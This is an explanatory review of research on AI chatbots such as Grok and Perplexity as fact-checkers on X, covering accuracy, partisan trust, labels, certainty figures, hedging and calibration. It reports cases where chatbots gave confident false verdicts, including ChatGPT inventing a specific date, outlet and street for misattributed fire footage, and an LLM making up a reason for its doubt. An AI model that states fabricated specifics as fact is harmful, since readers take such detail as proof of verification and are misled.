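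Grok confirmed about as many posts as it rejected, which is unusual for a fact-checker. Across 39 professional fact-checking organizations, only 8% of verdicts were "true". Community Notes, the system in which X users write and rate corrections, never displays a note that confirms a post. In the stamp experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, adding "TRUE" stamps stopped unstamped headlines from gaining credibility. Grok's confirmations might have a similar benefit, but nobody has tested this. A reply deep in a thread is also much easier to miss than a stamp on a headline.

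Readers often have no other fact-check to compare with Grok's. Grok's median response time was 59 seconds. Only 3.3% of the posts users asked Grok about ever displayed a Community Note, and the median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first request.

### How often the bots are right

Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both rated. In 13.6% of cases, one called the post true and the other called it false. In the remaining third, they disagreed less sharply, such as when one bot called a post true or false and the other gave a rating in between.

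When two bots contradict each other about a claim that is either true or false, one of them must be wrong. Since the bots contradicted each other 13.6% of the time, they were wrong at least 6.8% of the time on average. Their actual error rate is probably higher, because both can make the same mistake.

The later Perplexity check found a similar level of conflict. Perplexity's model contradicted Grok on about 64 (16%) of 400 posts that Grok had called true or false. Grok called 78% of the posts it answered true or false, so Perplexity's model would contradict it on roughly 12% of all the posts it answered.

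Renault and colleagues also compared the bots with professional fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%. The fact-checkers agreed with each other only somewhat more often, 64.0% of the time.

Agreement with an imperfect judge understates accuracy, and a simple model gives an idea of how much. Suppose there are three possible ratings, each fact-checker picks the right one with probability *q*, and mistakes fall evenly and independently on the other two. Two fact-checkers then agree with probability:

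*q*² + (1 − *q*)² / 2

For this to equal 0.64, *q* must be about 0.79. A bot that is right with probability *b* agrees with a fact-checker with probability:

*q* × *b* + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *b*) / 2

Under these assumptions, Grok would be right about 65% of the time and Perplexity about 69%. The true figures could be lower, since bots and people who rely on the same news reports will share some mistakes, and a shared mistake counts as agreement. The chatbots in the study by He and colleagues did much better, but on headlines that fact-checking sites had often already covered.

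Newer or differently configured models may close the gap. When the researchers used Grok-4 through its developer interface (API), it matched the fact-checkers 64% of the time. In the September revision, which Wack and Warren summarize, three fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. The gap shrank from 9.5 points to 1.4, but about half of that change occurred because the fact-checkers agreed less with each other, so the comparison depends heavily on which posts are in the sample.

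Community Notes provide another benchmark. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) reports that, in the first version of the study, the bots rated 21% to 28% of the posts that Community Notes deemed misleading as true. Some of these ratings don't contradict the notes. Wack and Warren looked at displayed notes on posts that Grok had judged true and found that 37.4% concerned framing, missing context, outdated information or side details, without disputing the central claim. If the same share applied to the earlier posts, the bots would have contradicted Community Notes on about 13% to 18% of the posts deemed misleading.

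### Misplaced fires and a fake airport

Averages like these hide the errors that most damage the bots' reputation, which tend to occur during breaking news. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Who gets Grokked the most?*, advises against trusting Grok on fast-moving stories and images of conflict, but accepts that it may be right more often than wrong overall.

In a trial that began in February 2026, the British fact-checking organization Full Fact asked Grok 4, ChatGPT 5 and three Gemini models neutral questions about false claims just before publishing its own articles on those claims, and again afterward. In five months it recorded 39 major errors, 33 of them before publication. Grok made 23 of those 33, alone or with other models.

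Grok said that footage of a blaze near Glasgow Central Station showed Tel Aviv after Iranian missiles had hit it. It also said a 2022 video of a fire in Saudi Arabia showed Tel Aviv. ChatGPT wrongly said the Glasgow clip matched footage "first posted by Israeli outlet N12 on October 26, 2024", and named the street in Tel Aviv where a residential building had supposedly burned. A reader would normally take a date, a news outlet and a street name as signs that someone had traced the footage. Full Fact did not measure whether anyone believed ChatGPT's answer, and it doesn't report whether either bot later corrected its claims about the fires.

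Grok first accepted an AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real, then used Full Fact's article to reject it, while two Gemini models still called it real. Grok also continued to describe a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant as real after publication. It withdrew an invented statement by Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but claimed in its new answer that he was not the mayor.

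Full Fact tested claims it was already preparing to debunk, so these cases are not a random sample of the bots' errors. It gives no total number of questions, so an error rate can't be calculated. Of the 33 errors before publication, 27 concerned pictures or video, whereas about 5% of the answered queries that Wack and Warren studied were about whether an image or video was authentic. Full Fact also used the models' APIs, which OpenAI said isn't how people normally use ChatGPT. OpenAI also objected that the questions contained links to posts instead of the images themselves. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that its website debunked the same claims when the company retested them.

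The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) examined the public bot in *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025). After Iran struck Israel in June 2025, an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport drew more than 6.8 million views. The man who uploaded it insisted it was real and challenged people to ask Grok. When he asked Grok himself, it called the footage "likely fabricated". Others kept asking, and Grok answered 312 times.

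Grok's answers about the video varied widely, sometimes within the same minute. Until a Community Note appeared, 31% of them confirmed that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Some attributed the damage to a missile attack the month before. Others placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and Grok cited the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport" in the video, though its only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic. A person who asked once had no sign that the next person might get the opposite answer.

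Grok's accuracy improved once the note appeared. It began citing the note within a minute and eventually cited it 67 times to reject the video, though a few later replies still described the footage as real.

A post seen more than four million times spread another wartime rumor, that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and was safe in Israel. DFRLab examined over 170 of Grok's replies and found that Grok consistently said it couldn't verify the rumor. Grok can therefore give an inconclusive answer on breaking news, at least when the claim is about a secret that no news report could confirm.

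People corrected the airport video and the Artemis image, so it matters whether bots reduce the number of human fact-checks. According to Indicator, a working paper by Zhou and Hou found that Community Notes activity in the three months after Grok's launch fell below the trend they would have expected without it. Renault and colleagues noticed a similar drop but don't claim that Grok caused it. Looking at individual posts, Bobek and colleagues found that Grok exchanges did not predict later correction activity. If bots do displace human contributors, the bots will also have fewer notes to cite.

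### When people know the answer came from Grok

In a preregistered experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that the bots' fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate. The researchers describe the effects as comparable to those in studies of professional fact-checking. Those studies used different claims and participants, so the comparison doesn't establish that a bot and a professional would be equally persuasive about the same post.

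In the experiment, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to a fact-check when they knew it came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. Trust in Grok was also highly polarized by party. Republicans presumably followed its fact-checks more readily, since they use Grok more.

Naming the AI that wrote an answer can greatly change the answer's effect on each party's members without changing its average effect. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an anonymous answer moves everyone's belief by 10 points. If the same answer under Grok's name moves Republicans by 13 points and Democrats by 7, the average in an evenly divided sample is still 10. Readers who saw only the average would conclude that the name made no difference.

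The result seems to conflict with He and colleagues' finding that a chatbot's perceived politics did not affect how much it reduced trust in false headlines. But their participants had to judge an unfamiliar chatbot by what it wrote. Grok has a reputation and a famous owner, Elon Musk, so people may have decided how much to trust it before reading its replies. Perplexity is probably less well known and isn't associated with a comparable public figure. The experiment can't distinguish this explanation from others, because Grok and Perplexity differ in more than their owners.

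*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) supports the idea that an AI's reputation affects how persuasive it is. ChatGPT was less persuasive in conversations about economic misconceptions when people perceived it as politically biased. The researchers were concerned that right-leaning participants had heard complaints about "woke AI" in the media before the experiment, which could have affected their responses.

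On X, the bot's name is always visible. People who tag Grok have chosen it, and many presumably trust it, but others reading the thread did not choose it. A Democrat who sees Grok's reply under a friend's post may discount it even when it is right. Republicans' greater trust in Grok could be useful, because Grok often rejects posts by other Republicans, but it could also make Grok's mistakes more persuasive. Renault and colleagues found that beliefs became more accurate on average, but this doesn't show how each party reacted to wrong answers.

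### AI labels, community notes and professional fact-checkers

Grok's name helps it with one party and probably hurts it with the other, but a label that names only "AI" may have a different reputation. Hegemann's *The effects of different fact-checking interventions on engagement with political misinformation* compared such labels with those from professional fact-checkers and other users. All 1,450 participants were Republicans, so the experiment has no results for Democrats.

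In September 2025, participants scrolled through 17 posts in a simulated version of Facebook. The posts came from fictional Republicans and endorsed real statements by Donald Trump, 12 of them misleading and five true. Each misleading post was equally likely to carry a label from "Fact-checkers", "Other users" or "AI", or no label. Reacting to a post, reposting it or commenting on it counted as engagement.

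The main analysis leaves out the 241 people who never engaged with anything. The table shows how each label changed engagement with misleading posts, in percentage points.

| Label | People who engaged at least once | All participants |
|---|---|---|
| None (engagement rate) | 57.5% | 53.3% |
| AI | −2.3 | −2.8 |
| Other users | −2.1 | −2.7 |
| Fact-checkers | −1.0 | −1.5 |

The AI label reduced engagement by 1.3 points more than the fact-checkers' label, a small but statistically significant difference that persisted in several further checks. The label from other users also reduced engagement more than the fact-checkers' label, but that difference did not persist. The effect of the fact-checkers' label falls just short of significance in the main analysis and is significant when all participants are included, so Hegemann's conclusion in the report that professional fact-checkers had no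 influence on engagement is too strong.

Labels also helped people distinguish true posts from misleading ones. Participants engaged with true posts 1.5 points more often than with misleading ones when there was no label, and 4.4 points more often when there was a label of any kind.

All these effects are small. Even the AI label reduced engagement by only about 4%, whereas the warning labels in Martel and Rand's experiments reduced willingness to share false headlines by about 25%. Republicans reading endorsements of Trump may be especially hard to influence. Engagement is also a rougher measure than sharing, because an angry comment under a false post counts the same as an approving repost.

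Five years earlier, Yaqub and colleagues had found that AI labels made Republicans more willing to share false news. Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement*, suggests that Republicans may now see AI as less biased than human fact-checkers or other users, but the experiment didn't test this. Its sample was also younger than Republicans in general (66% were under 50, compared with 35% of the party), and younger people may be more used to getting answers from AI. Weighting the results by age, gender, ethnicity and education left the AI label's advantage over fact-checkers at 1.3 points.

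## Certainty percentages and evidence shown beside the verdict

Someone who sees "Grok" or "AI" on a fact-check knows what produced it, but not how far to trust this particular verdict. A certainty percentage or the evidence behind the verdict might help. In the experiment that included the windmill claim, Warren and colleagues showed people both. Participants used the AI's verdict about twice as often when it was right as when it was wrong. The evidence probably explains most of this difference, since the percentages were no higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones and so could not have helped.

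### Eight claims with two documents each

The 208 participants, all native English speakers, judged the same eight claims from professional fact-checking sites. For each claim they saw a verdict, a certainty percentage and two boxes that opened to show short passages of evidence. They were asked to imagine that their job was publishing assessments of claims, and had five minutes to choose between "Use AI prediction" and "Do more research".

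Chance decided whether a participant saw explanations of the verdicts, explanations of the uncertainty, or only a sentence repeating the verdict and percentage.

| Claim (shortened) | AI's verdict | Certainty | Was the AI right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% of Americans support background checks for all gun buyers | True | 76% | Yes |
| A satanic-themed hotel is opening in Texas | False | 67% | Yes |
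| A scone can equal a third of one's daily calories | True | 35% | Yes |
| A windmill could never repay the energy used to build it | False | 31% | Yes |
| All tea bags contain harmful microplastics | True | 73% | No |
| Lagan Valley is one of the least wooded areas in Northern Ireland | False | 78% | No |
| Cristiano Ronaldo was the only captain without a rainbow armband at Euro 2020 | True | 29% | No |
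| The top issue for college students is the economy | False | 49% | No |

The researchers chose the claims so that high and low certainty were equally common among right and wrong verdicts. Average certainty was 52% for the right verdicts and 57% for the wrong ones, so a participant who relied only on the percentages would have done no better than chance.

### How often people used the AI's verdict

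| | All participants | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 73.4% | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| AI wrong | 35.7% | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| High certainty | 62.6% | 57.9% | 65.6% | 64.5% |
| Low certainty | 46.5% | 45.7% | 50.0% | 43.8% |

People used the AI's verdicts 38 percentage points more often when they were right than when they were wrong, and 16 points more often when they came with high certainty rather than low. The paper doesn't report how the two effects combined. If they simply add up, people used about 44% of the wrong verdicts shown with high certainty and 28% of those shown with low certainty.

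The type of explanation made no statistically significant difference. People who read explanations of the verdict used wrong verdicts 7 points more often than people who read explanations of the uncertainty. But the experiment was only large enough to detect medium-sized effects reliably, so this difference could be real or due to chance.

Participants also ticked the information they had used, choosing the evidence in 68% of decisions, the explanation in 52%, the verdict in 41%, the certainty percentage in 31% and their own knowledge in 20%.

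### "False", with 31% certainty

The instructions described certainty as the AI's confidence that its verdict was correct, from 1% (very low) to 99% (very high). This encourages people to misread the 31% as the chance that "False" was right, though a cautious participant might just take it as a reason to open the evidence.

The percentage is really based on entropy, or how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible labels. The main text of the paper mentions only "True" and "False", but the appendix adds a third label, "not enough information". For three labels with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, the entropy is:

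*H* = −(*p*₁ × log *p*₁ + *p*₂ × log *p*₂ + *p*₃ × log *p*₃)

The paper gives no formula for turning this into a percentage. A common method is to divide *H* by its highest possible value, log 3, and subtract the result from 1. Two very different situations then produce the same 31%:

| Probability of "False" | Probability of "True" | Probability of "not enough information" | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
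| 73% | 17% | 10% | 31% |
| 49.5% | 49% | 1.5% | 31% |

In the first case the model clearly favours "False", and in the second it is close to guessing. A reader who sees only "31%" can't tell which case applies.

The explanation of the uncertainty didn't help much either. Both of its reasons for the low certainty were similarities in wording between the evidence and the claim. The first was that the evidence contained the phrase "will 'never generate' the energy invested", which resembles the claim. But that phrase comes from a headline saying that a professor did *not* say this. The second was that "expended to" in the evidence resembles "invested in building" in the claim, which is no reason to think the claim true.

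The claim's wording was a better reason for doubt. It is that a windmill *could* never generate as much energy as was used to build it, and according to the evidence, this may be true of a badly placed one. "False" is the correct answer in the experiment because the claim misleads people about windmills in general, but someone who read it literally could defend "True". A sentence about badly placed windmills would have been more useful than any percentage.

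People disagree about what certainty percentages mean. In Warren and colleagues' interviews for *When Should I Trust This?*, some people took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was correct. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during a single interview. Most still preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence", because numbers seemed more exact.

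### Did the percentages themselves matter?

The percentages may not have caused the 16-point difference between high and low certainty. Each claim always appeared with the same percentage, so high and low certainty were tested on different claims, four each. Conflicting evidence can lower a model's certainty and also make readers hesitate. For the scone claim, one document put an average scone at a fifth of a woman's daily calories, while the other described a scone that reached 38%. Participants might have wanted more research on that claim even without seeing the 35% certainty figure.

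The experiment with 5,151 people in *When Should I Trust This?* is a better test because Warren and colleagues randomly assigned high or low confidence to the same answers about gardening, maths and medicine. Each group saw the confidence as a percentage (85% or 30%), a label, a speech bubble or a phrase in the answer. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. Their ratings of right and wrong answers differed by about the same amount. So stated confidence has only a small effect on people, at least when they look at one screenshot and have nothing to decide.

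After people learned whether the answer was right, their trust fell by an average of 0.57 points if they had seen high confidence and 0.41 if they had seen low confidence. The researchers suggest that people judge confident errors especially harshly. That may be so, but people probably also trusted the high-confidence answers more to begin with, which left more room for their trust to fall.

### Evidence one click away

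About 64% of participants in the fact-checking experiment opened both evidence documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. Among those who saw no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that saw one. Participants seem to have relied on the explanations in place of reading some of the evidence.

Explanations of the AI's uncertainty didn't detectably increase overreliance, although persuasive false explanations had made wrong verdicts more harmful in other experiments. This is probably because these explanations quoted the evidence, so readers could use the quotations to spot mistakes. For the tea bag claim, all three points in the explanation counted against the AI's own verdict, and one quoted a passage that said "but not all tea bags". One participant commented, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the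 AI's logic."

Chatbots usually provide links instead, and people often ignore them. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer difficult questions with help from a fictional LLM called Theta. Its answers came with explanations, clickable sources, both or neither. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers, though by less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones.

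Yet Warren and colleagues report that participants clicked a source only 22% to 28% of the time, and they suspect that the links helped mainly by looking credible. I am only partly convinced, because a credible-looking link should make a wrong answer more persuasive too. The reduced reliance on wrong answers probably came from the people who clicked.

The documents in the fact-checking experiment were also unusually helpful. For all eight claims, at least one document pointed fairly plainly to the right answer. One windmill passage opened with "Factually Inaccurate", and one hotel passage stated that "the claim is fabricated". People searching the web during breaking news may find nothing so direct, in which case easy access to the evidence would help them less.

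The researchers hid the sources of the passages so that participants' opinions of those sources wouldn't affect the results, and asked everyone to assume that the documents were reasonably reliable. Many participants complained about this. Some tried to guess the source from the formatting, or trusted a passage more because it contained statistics. The sources also weren't completely hidden, since the tea bag passages name Organic India and The Tea Spot, which advertise their own tea bags as plastic-free. An attentive reader could see that these companies had something to gain from worrying people about other brands.

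### "Do more research" is not "the AI is wrong"

The researchers first planned to ask participants whether each claim was true or false. In trial sessions, participants answered by reading the evidence and paid little attention to the AI, so the researchers added the time limit and asked instead whether participants would use the AI's prediction.

The experiment doesn't measure belief, because a participant who chose "Do more research" might have thought the AI was wrong, or might have agreed with it but wanted more information. A follow-up question distinguished the two, but the published results combine the answers. People rejected correct verdicts 27% of the time, but this was often caution and not necessarily a mistake.

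Participants could also be cautious without having to do the extra research. Someone checking a rumour on their phone would have to spend time on that research, so they might accept wrong verdicts more often than the 36% in this experiment.

Participants who trusted the AI more were more likely to use its verdicts (a correlation of 0.43) and less likely to use the evidence (−0.29). The paper reports negative correlations between trust and use of the verdicts within each of the three groups. With such similar group averages, those are practically impossible to reconcile with the positive overall correlation, so the negative signs are probably wrong. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found a similar link with AI answers that were right 70% of the time. People who trusted the AI more accepted more of its answers (0.57), but their trust in the supporting information was unrelated to how many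 answers they accepted (0.06).

### Telling people how accurate the checker is

A certainty percentage applies to one verdict, but a developer could instead state how often the checker is right overall. *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* (Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two studies with 1,372 people. Participants read a false claim that a fall in gun ownership had given Kentucky its lowest rate of violent crime in 50 years. An automated fact-checker then corrected the claim, stating that gun ownership had not changed.

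In the first study, 302 people guessed how accurate such a checker would be before they saw the correction. Their guesses averaged 70% but ranged from 0% to 100%. In the second study, the researchers told about half of the participants that the checker was 67% accurate and the rest that it was 97% accurate. The lower figure is close to the accuracy that the comparison with professional fact-checkers implied for Grok and Perplexity on X.

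People who read "97%" believed the false claim less than people who read "67%", by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Their existing views also mattered less. The researchers combined political ideology and attitude to gun control into a seven-point score. Each extra point in favour of gun control went with 0.43 points more belief in the claim after the correction among people who read "67%", but only 0.28 points more among those who read "97%".

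Amaddio and colleagues interpret this as bias: people use a checker's fallibility as an excuse to dismiss corrections they don't like. But an unbiased reader would show the same pattern. Suppose a reader thinks a claim has a probability *p* of being true, and a checker that is right with probability *a* calls it false. If the checker is equally accurate on true and false claims, the probability that the claim is true becomes:

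*p* × (1 − *a*) / (*p* × (1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*) × *a*)

| Reader's belief before the verdict | After "False" from a 67% checker | After "False" from a 97% checker |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 1% |
| 50% | 33% | 3% |
| 80% | 66% | 11% |

The most and least sceptical readers end up 55 points apart with the weaker checker and 10 points apart with the stronger one. Relying more on what you already think makes sense when the checker is often wrong.

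The 97% figure reduced the influence of existing views by about a third, much less than the formula suggests. The comparison is rough because agreement on a seven-point scale is not a probability. Many participants may also not have believed the figure. They rated the 97% checker's reliability at 4.99 out of 7 and the 67% checker's at 4.53, a small difference for such different claims. They also learned the figure only after reading the correction, when some had probably made up their minds.

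Participants' general trust in AI seems to have mattered more than the stated accuracy. Each additional point of support for gun control was associated with 0.42 points more belief among participants with low trust in AI, but only 0.13 points more among those with high trust. The researchers measured trust rather than assigning it, so some other difference between participants may explain this result.

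The study used one false claim, which suited supporters of gun control, and one correction, which was right, so it can't show whether advertising "97% accurate" would make a wrong verdict more harmful. That is the obvious danger of a high figure. The study also had no group without a correction. In the team's earlier data from about 1,500 people who saw no correction, attitudes to gun control correlated with belief in the claim at 0.44, compared with 0.34 for the 67% checker and 0.23 for the 97% checker. This suggests that even the 67% checker had some effect.

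### Evidence from an AI or from a person

Evidence may affect trust differently when an AI has gathered it. Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When an AI Says It Is False*, randomly assigned 291 American adults to fact-checks attributed to either an AI or human fact-checkers. The fact-checks either cited information that contradicted the post ("evidence-based"), pointed to suspicious wording ("feature-based"), or gave no reason ("black box").

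On average, people trusted the AI about as much as human fact-checkers. Liao and colleagues explain this with two opposing stereotypes. People think of machines as objective and precise, which raises their trust, but also as lacking human judgment, which lowers it. Evidence-based checks were easier to understand than feature-based ones, but were more likely to make people think of AI as lacking human judgment. According to Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons*, participants thought AI was good at spotting telltale wording and people were better at comparing evidence from several sources.

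If so, citing evidence has a drawback for an AI checker that it doesn't have for a human one, because people doubt that a machine can weigh evidence. This doubt may fade as people get used to chatbots that search the web.

Opposing stereotypes could also explain why other comparisons of AI and human fact-checkers disagree. *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (Chae and Tewksbury, 2024) reports three experiments with 3,978 people, in which fact-checks still helped people tell true from false when they knew AI was involved. In some cases, Republicans also saw less political bias in these fact-checks. The University of Colorado Boulder (2026) describes a study in which AI fact-checks reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives, whereas Hegemann's experiment found a small advantage for the AI label among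 Republicans. The balance between the two stereotypes may vary with the topic, the sample and the year.

Liao and colleagues found equal trust, but each of the six versions had only about 49 people, so the study could have missed a modest difference. They also mainly measured trust, and people can trust a fact-check that is wrong.

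## Hedged answers and the gap between model confidence and user confidence

Chatbots rarely attach a certainty percentage to an answer and usually express any doubt in words. Two experiments on factual questions measured how people respond to such words, or to their absence, when the AI is often wrong. In the first, people who saw "I'm not sure, but" or similar in front of half the answers followed wrong answers 52% of the time, compared with 67% for people who saw no hedges. Both groups followed right answers about equally often. In the second, people could barely tell an LLM's right answers from its wrong ones, although the model's internal probabilities separated them fairly well. Neither experiment used news claims, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to fact-checks.

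### Hedges in front of medical answers

For *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 Americans in September 2023 to answer eight yes/no medical questions that most laypeople couldn't answer from memory. The AI's answers, four right and four wrong, came from Copilot in Bing, an early search engine with a built-in LLM. Participants could also click the links in the answers or search the web. Some of the same researchers later ran the experiment with the fictional LLM Theta.

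One group saw the original answers, which opened with "Yes" or "No". For a second group, the researchers replaced that opening in half of the answers with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". A third group saw impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". A fourth group had no AI. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge was no indication of whether an answer was right.

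| Group | Gave the AI's answer when it was right | Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges on half the answers | 90.2% | 52.2% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedges on half the answers | 88.7% | 59.9% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 77.9% | 35.3% | 74.2% |

These estimates come from separate statistical models, so the columns don't average out exactly. The gain in overall accuracy from first-person hedges was statistically significant, while the smaller gain from impersonal hedges was not. The people without an AI did best, which is not very surprising given that the AI was wrong half the time.

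The paper's main conclusion is that first-person hedges work better, but the two hedged groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or in how often they agreed with the AI, and the pattern reverses for individual answers. In the impersonal group, agreement was 84.7% for answers without a hedge and 70.9% for answers with one. In the first-person group, it was 79.5% and 73.4%, a smaller difference that could be due to chance.

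One explanation is that "I'm not sure" made people warier of the AI in general, even when it didn't hedge. Participants' comments fit this. In the first-person group, 20.7% attributed the doubt to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group, where people more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. The first-person group was also less willing to use the system in future (2.91 on a five-point scale, against 3.25 without hedges and 3.36 with impersonal ones), which might lead a developer to leave the hedges out.

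The group averages don't show that people followed the AI's correct answers less often when it hedged. In the impersonal group, people followed 94.8% of correct unhedged answers but only 83.1% of correct hedged ones. The drop in the first-person group was smaller, from 92.9% to 89.2%.

Hedges can have much larger effects when people have no other information. In a simulated trivia task in *Relying on the Unreliable*, an earlier 2024 paper, people relied on an answer introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little. In the medical experiment, by contrast, the hedge came before an explanation with links, and people could look things up.

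### What the model's probabilities show and what users believe

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared users' confidence in an LLM's answers with the model's own confidence. The paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

For multiple-choice questions, the researchers took the probabilities that GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 gave to the letters A, B, C and D and scaled them to add up to 100%. They used the probability of the chosen letter as the model's confidence. Short trivia answers have no fixed options, so the researchers showed GPT-4o mini its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true" as its confidence.

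In a test of users' confidence, 301 people each saw 40 questions with the LLM's answer and usually an explanation. They estimated the probability that each answer was right. They never saw the model's probabilities, so they had to judge from the text and what they already knew.

The calibration gap is the difference between how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy and how well users' confidence does. Steyvers and colleagues measured this match with expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bands by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and weights each difference by the number of answers in the band:

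ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

Here *n*ₘ is the number of answers in band *m* and *N* is the total. An invented set of 100 verdicts shows the calculation:

| Band | Verdicts | Average confidence | Right | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 60% | 10 (50%) | 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02 |
| Medium | 30 | 80% | 21 (70%) | 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03 |
| High | 50 | 96% | 47 (94%) | 0.50 × 0.02 = 0.01 |

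The checker's expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.06. Suppose its explanations all sound equally good and readers are 90% confident in every verdict. Since 78 of the 100 verdicts are right, the readers' ECE is 0.90 − 0.78 = 0.12. The calibration gap is the difference between the readers' ECE and the checker's, 0.12 − 0.06 = 0.06.

The discrimination gap concerns how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If ties count as half, the invented checker has an AUC of 0.77, while its readers have 0.5 because they are equally confident in every verdict. Readers who were 78% confident in every verdict would have a perfect ECE of 0, but their AUC would still be 0.5.

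The table gives the real results. The last column is for wording matched to the model's confidence.

| Measure and model | Model's confidence | Users, default explanations | Users, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| ECE, PaLM2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| ECE, GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| AUC, GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| AUC, PaLM2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
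| AUC, GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

With default explanations, the calibration gap was large for the two older models (0.16 and 0.14) but only 0.02 for GPT-4o mini, whose internal confidence was somewhat too low.

The choice of questions may also explain part of the users' overconfidence. The researchers spread the questions evenly across levels of model confidence, which meant including many hard ones. GPT-4o mini was right on 85% of the full set of 5,000 trivia questions but on only 63% of those that people saw, so someone who knew roughly how often the model is usually right would have looked overconfident here. The discrimination gap, which was between 0.14 and 0.19 for all three models, is the stronger finding. The choice of questions can't explain it, because overrating every answer by the same amount leaves the AUC unchanged.

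### Length without information

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied how certain the answers sounded and how long they were. The answers used "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and users' confidence rose at each step. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third version gave no explanation, only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]".

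People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. But the explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical test gave moderate evidence of no difference. Most participants lacked the expertise to check an explanation of, say, a physics problem.

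### Matching the words to the model's confidence

Matched wording uses "I am not sure" when the model's confidence is low, "I am somewhat sure" when it is medium and "I am sure" when it is high. By the figures above, matching the wording closed 65% of the discrimination gap for GPT-3.5, 35% for PaLM2 and 51% for GPT-4o mini. It also closed 71% of the calibration gap for GPT-3.5 and 48% for PaLM2. For GPT-4o mini, users ended up better calibrated than the model.

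No participant used a chatbot that matched its tone to its confidence. Different people had seen the same question answered in different tones, and the researchers simulated matching by keeping only the ratings where the tone fit the model's confidence. They also chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence that gave the best results on the same data, which inflates the measured improvement. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the improvement for GPT-3.5 was a little over half as large as with the best ones (an ECE of 0.203 and an AUC of 0.649).

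The low-confidence explanations differed from the others in content as well as tone. The researchers had asked the LLM to explain why it was not sure, and it sometimes made up a reason. One question was about two carts that collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 had correctly answered that they then have the same velocity, but its low-confidence explanation said they might be moving in different directions. A shorter version ended with a different answer. Readers may therefore have lost confidence because of the bad reasoning as well as the hedge. In a follow-up with 81 people, the LLM instead rewrote its default explanation in a more or less certain tone. The results were similar, which makes this less of a concern.

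Matched wording did not improve people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions. They agreed with the LLM 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the LLM had been right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that answer A is doubtful doesn't tell people whether to pick B, C or D. With a fact-check, however, a reader's confidence in a "False" verdict is largely the same thing as their belief about the claim, so better-placed confidence would itself be an improvement.

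### Is moderate wording best?

Xu, Song and Lee had 156 people play Codenames, a word-guessing game, with help from a simulated LLM that expressed low, medium or high uncertainty in words. Medium uncertainty led to higher trust, satisfaction and performance than either low or high uncertainty, whether or not the AI was accurate.

The researchers' summary describes medium uncertainty as "expressed in plain text", which could mean either a mild hedge or a statement with no hedge, so it doesn't establish that chatbots should say "probably". If it meant a statement with no hedge, the result would resemble that of the tone experiment, in which "medium confidence" meant an ordinary flat answer. For Steyvers and colleagues, medium meant "I am somewhat sure", and it produced less confidence than "I am sure". The summary also gives no effect sizes, and players of a word game, unlike many readers of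 a fact-check, can judge the AI's suggestions for themselves.

### How informative are the hedges in today's answers?

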